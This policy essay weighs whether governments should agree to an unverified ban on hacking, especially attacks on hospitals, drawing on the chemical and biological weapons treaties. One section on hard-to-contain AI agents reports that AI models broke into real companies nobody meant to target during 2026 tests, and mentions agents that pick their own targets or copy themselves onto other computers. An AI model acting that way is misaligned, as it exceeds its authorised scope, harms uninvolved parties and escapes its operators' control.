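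This conclusion is bad news for a cyber treaty, because governments find hacking extremely useful and keep getting better at it. Brown and Friedman call this perhaps the biggest obstacle to agreement. They think Russia wanted a treaty because it was behind in the technology, and the United States resisted because it was ahead. They also expected verification to be harder than for chemical or biological weapons, partly because hacking is so cheap that there would be many governments and groups to watch.

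They predicted that governments were unlikely to agree on a cyber convention in the coming years. Twelve years later there is still none.

### What the count of countries can show

Brown and Friedman acknowledge that nobody had reliably estimated how many countries would have disarmed without the treaties. The timing is consistent with the treaties persuading governments to disarm, but also with governments writing the treaties after they had already decided to disarm. The American case fits the second explanation, since Nixon gave up biological weapons more than two years before the BWC opened for signature. The chemical treaty opened for signature just after the Cold War, when many governments had other reasons to disarm.

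The fall after 1993 is also weak evidence that verification doesn't matter. It began before the first inspections in 1997, but some governments may have destroyed their weapons early because they expected inspectors and did not want to declare a stock. Brown and Friedman argue that the two treaties are more alike in practice than on paper, because no member has requested a challenge inspection. They overlook the thousands of routine inspections and the supervised destruction of declared stocks.

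A count of countries also gives a small programme the same weight as a large one. If Australia had closed a few laboratories while the Soviet Union opened dozens, the count would have fallen. The data on secret programmes are unreliable too. Brown and Friedman's notes list the Soviet Union among the countries that began pursuing biological weapons in the 1970s or 1980s, but Leitenberg dates the start of its programme to 1928.

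Still, the Soviet case supports their view that usefulness matters, since Soviet leaders evidently thought biological weapons were worth having and broke the treaty to keep them. It also shows that governments can disagree about how useful a weapon is, because the United States had just given up its own biological weapons.

Brown and Friedman's argument is weaker when they treat all hacking as one weapon. Spying is valuable to almost every government, and disabling an enemy's radar could help win a battle. Shutting down a hospital has much less military value and could provoke retaliation. By their reasoning, governments should be more willing to give up attacks on hospitals than to give up hacking in general.

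### AI agents that are hard to contain

A weapon is less attractive if it might harm its user. Brown and Friedman thought this was less of a problem for cyber weapons than for biological weapons, because an attacker whose program spread out of control could tell its own defenders which flaw to repair.

That remedy works less well against an AI agent, which might find another flaw after defenders fix the first. During tests in 2026, AI models broke into real companies that nobody had meant to attack. A military agent that did the same could damage an ally's power grid or start a conflict its government did not want.

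Governments therefore have a reason for restraint that they lacked in 2014, but it is probably too weak to make them give up AI hacking. Agents have also become much more useful, as AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed, and they are easier to stop than an epidemic, at least while their operators control the computers they run on. Governments are more likely to try to improve their control over agents than to stop using them.

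Governments might accept a narrower promise not to release agents that choose their own targets or copy themselves onto other people's computers. These agents are the most likely to cause trouble for the government that releases them, and a government could keep the promise and still spy.

### The case for an unverified ban

A ban gives other governments grounds to object when they discover a violation. Without the BWC, the Soviet programme would have been secret but legal, and American and British officials could not have demanded its closure on the grounds that it violated a treaty. Their demands did not persuade Gorbachev, but they contributed to Yeltsin's admission.

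Governments can also punish violations under national law without waiting for international inspectors. After European governments accused Russia of killing Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, Stricker (2026) argued that a 1991 American law might require the United States to make its own finding within 60 days and impose new sanctions. A similar law could penalise a government for hacking hospitals. In 2018, the United States accused China of violating their 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, even though nobody could inspect compliance.

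Another benefit of a ban is that states can enforce it through domestic criminal law. The BWC requires each member to prohibit biological weapons on its own territory, where police can search a company or a home in ways that no foreign inspector could. Under a cyber ban, police could investigate a contractor who sold a foreign sabotage unit access to a hospital's network. But they would be unlikely to arrest their own government's hackers for following orders, just as Soviet police did not arrest the scientists who made anthrax.

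Governments can also add checks to a ban later. In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, the UN set up a procedure to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks, with the Geneva Protocol as its legal basis. The Protocol's wording also helped define a war crime in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. But the UN procedure came 62 years after the Protocol, and the BWC still has no inspectors after 54 years. A cyber ban would therefore have to be worth having even if inspections were never added.

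### The case against one

Critics say an unverified ban restrains only honest governments. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to talk to China about AI without signing anything. It cites a 1920s treaty that limited the battleships of five naval powers. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. A secret violation could do more harm than Japan's open withdrawal, because the other members would not know to respond.

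How much the lack of verification matters depends on what honest governments give up by complying. The United States gave up little under the Biological Weapons Convention because it had already renounced biological weapons. It would lose much of its intelligence gathering under a ban on all unauthorised intrusion, but almost nothing under a ban on attacking hospitals.

False accusations are another risk of a ban that cannot be verified. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons, and the UN Security Council rejected the charge. The US State Department has found that Russia, China and North Korea failed to meet their commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The treaty has no inspectorate to examine such claims. Governments would also argue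 about who carried out a cyberattack. But governments make false accusations without a ban too. The Soviet Union began falsely accusing the United States of germ warfare in 1949, more than 20 years before the BWC.

The most serious danger of an unverified ban is that governments will trust it too much. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the BWC failed to detect the Soviet programme, and they conclude that an international AI agreement will probably need effective verification. This is compatible with Brown and Friedman's view, because a government may keep a promise that nobody can verify, but other governments should not rely on it. Brown and Friedman note that countries which gave up chemical and biological weapons kept their defences and sometimes strengthened them. Members of a cyber ban would have good reason to do the same, since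 the same repairs keep out both foreign governments and criminals.

An unverified ban on attacking hospitals and similar services therefore seems worth having, because honest members would lose little by obeying it even if others cheated. Extending the ban to all intrusion without verification does not seem worthwhile, since members would have to give up a great deal to obey it and few governments would believe it.

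### James Lewis's doubts about AI agreements

Even a modest ban needs governments that are willing to negotiate. Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that calls for an international agreement on AI are unrealistic, and that the major powers would first have to agree that they face the same danger and need to deal with it. American and Soviet leaders did so after coming close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Lewis thinks that China believes it can manage the risks of AI without pausing development, and that it might use negotiations to slow down the United States. He would keep the number of participating countries small and build on existing treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

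Lewis writes about AI and biological weapons, so only part of his argument applies to hacking. He thinks AI makes sophisticated pathogens easier to design but leaves them unpredictable and hard to use, so governments still have good reasons to avoid them. Governments already hack routinely, so they have less reason to hold back without a ban and more to lose by accepting one. They also have no equivalent of the Biological Weapons Convention to build on, because the cybercrime conventions deal with individuals and companies.

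His political conditions apply equally to hacking. Since he wrote, the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests they share some worries about accidents. They have not shown the same interest in limiting deliberate attacks.

### Revulsion at poison and attacks on hospitals

People condemned poison as a weapon long before there was a chemical industry to inspect. The rules Francis Lieber wrote for the Union Army in 1863 prohibited it entirely. The Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907 did too, but they did not stop the gas attacks of the First World War.

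Revulsion had more influence on diplomacy after the war, when public opinion kept gas under discussion though many officials would have preferred to leave it alone. In 1920, military advisers to the League of Nations judged gas no crueller than certain other weapons if armies used it only against soldiers. The League's Council condemned it anyway, in part because the press knew the subject was on the agenda. The next year Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, warned that aircraft could drop poison bombs on cities.

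Scholars disagree about how far the taboo restrained armies. Brown and Friedman cite Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, who argue that the taboo helped prevent chemical warfare, but they themselves give more weight to threats of retaliation. Price also argues that nothing about gas itself made banning it more natural than banning, for example, flamethrowers. If he is right, people could develop a taboo against some kinds of hacking too.

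Brown and Friedman doubted this because cyber weapons are "elegant in use" and generally leave no pictures of dead civilians. Attacks on hospitals are the most likely exception, but even there the harm can be hard to see. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a test result was one of several factors in a patient's death. A death like that is harder to blame on an attacker than one from poison gas, and few people outside the hospital would have known about it without the hospital's investigation.

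Outrage over hospital attacks, unlike the taboo on poison, is also about the victims rather than the method. Many people find a stock of nerve gas horrifying even if nobody uses it, but a file containing an exploit is unlikely to provoke that reaction. Public outrage could therefore help to enforce a ban on attacking hospitals but would do much less to enforce a ban on preparing to attack them. The outrage would probably be stronger if health authorities investigated every such attack and published the number of deaths and cancelled operations.
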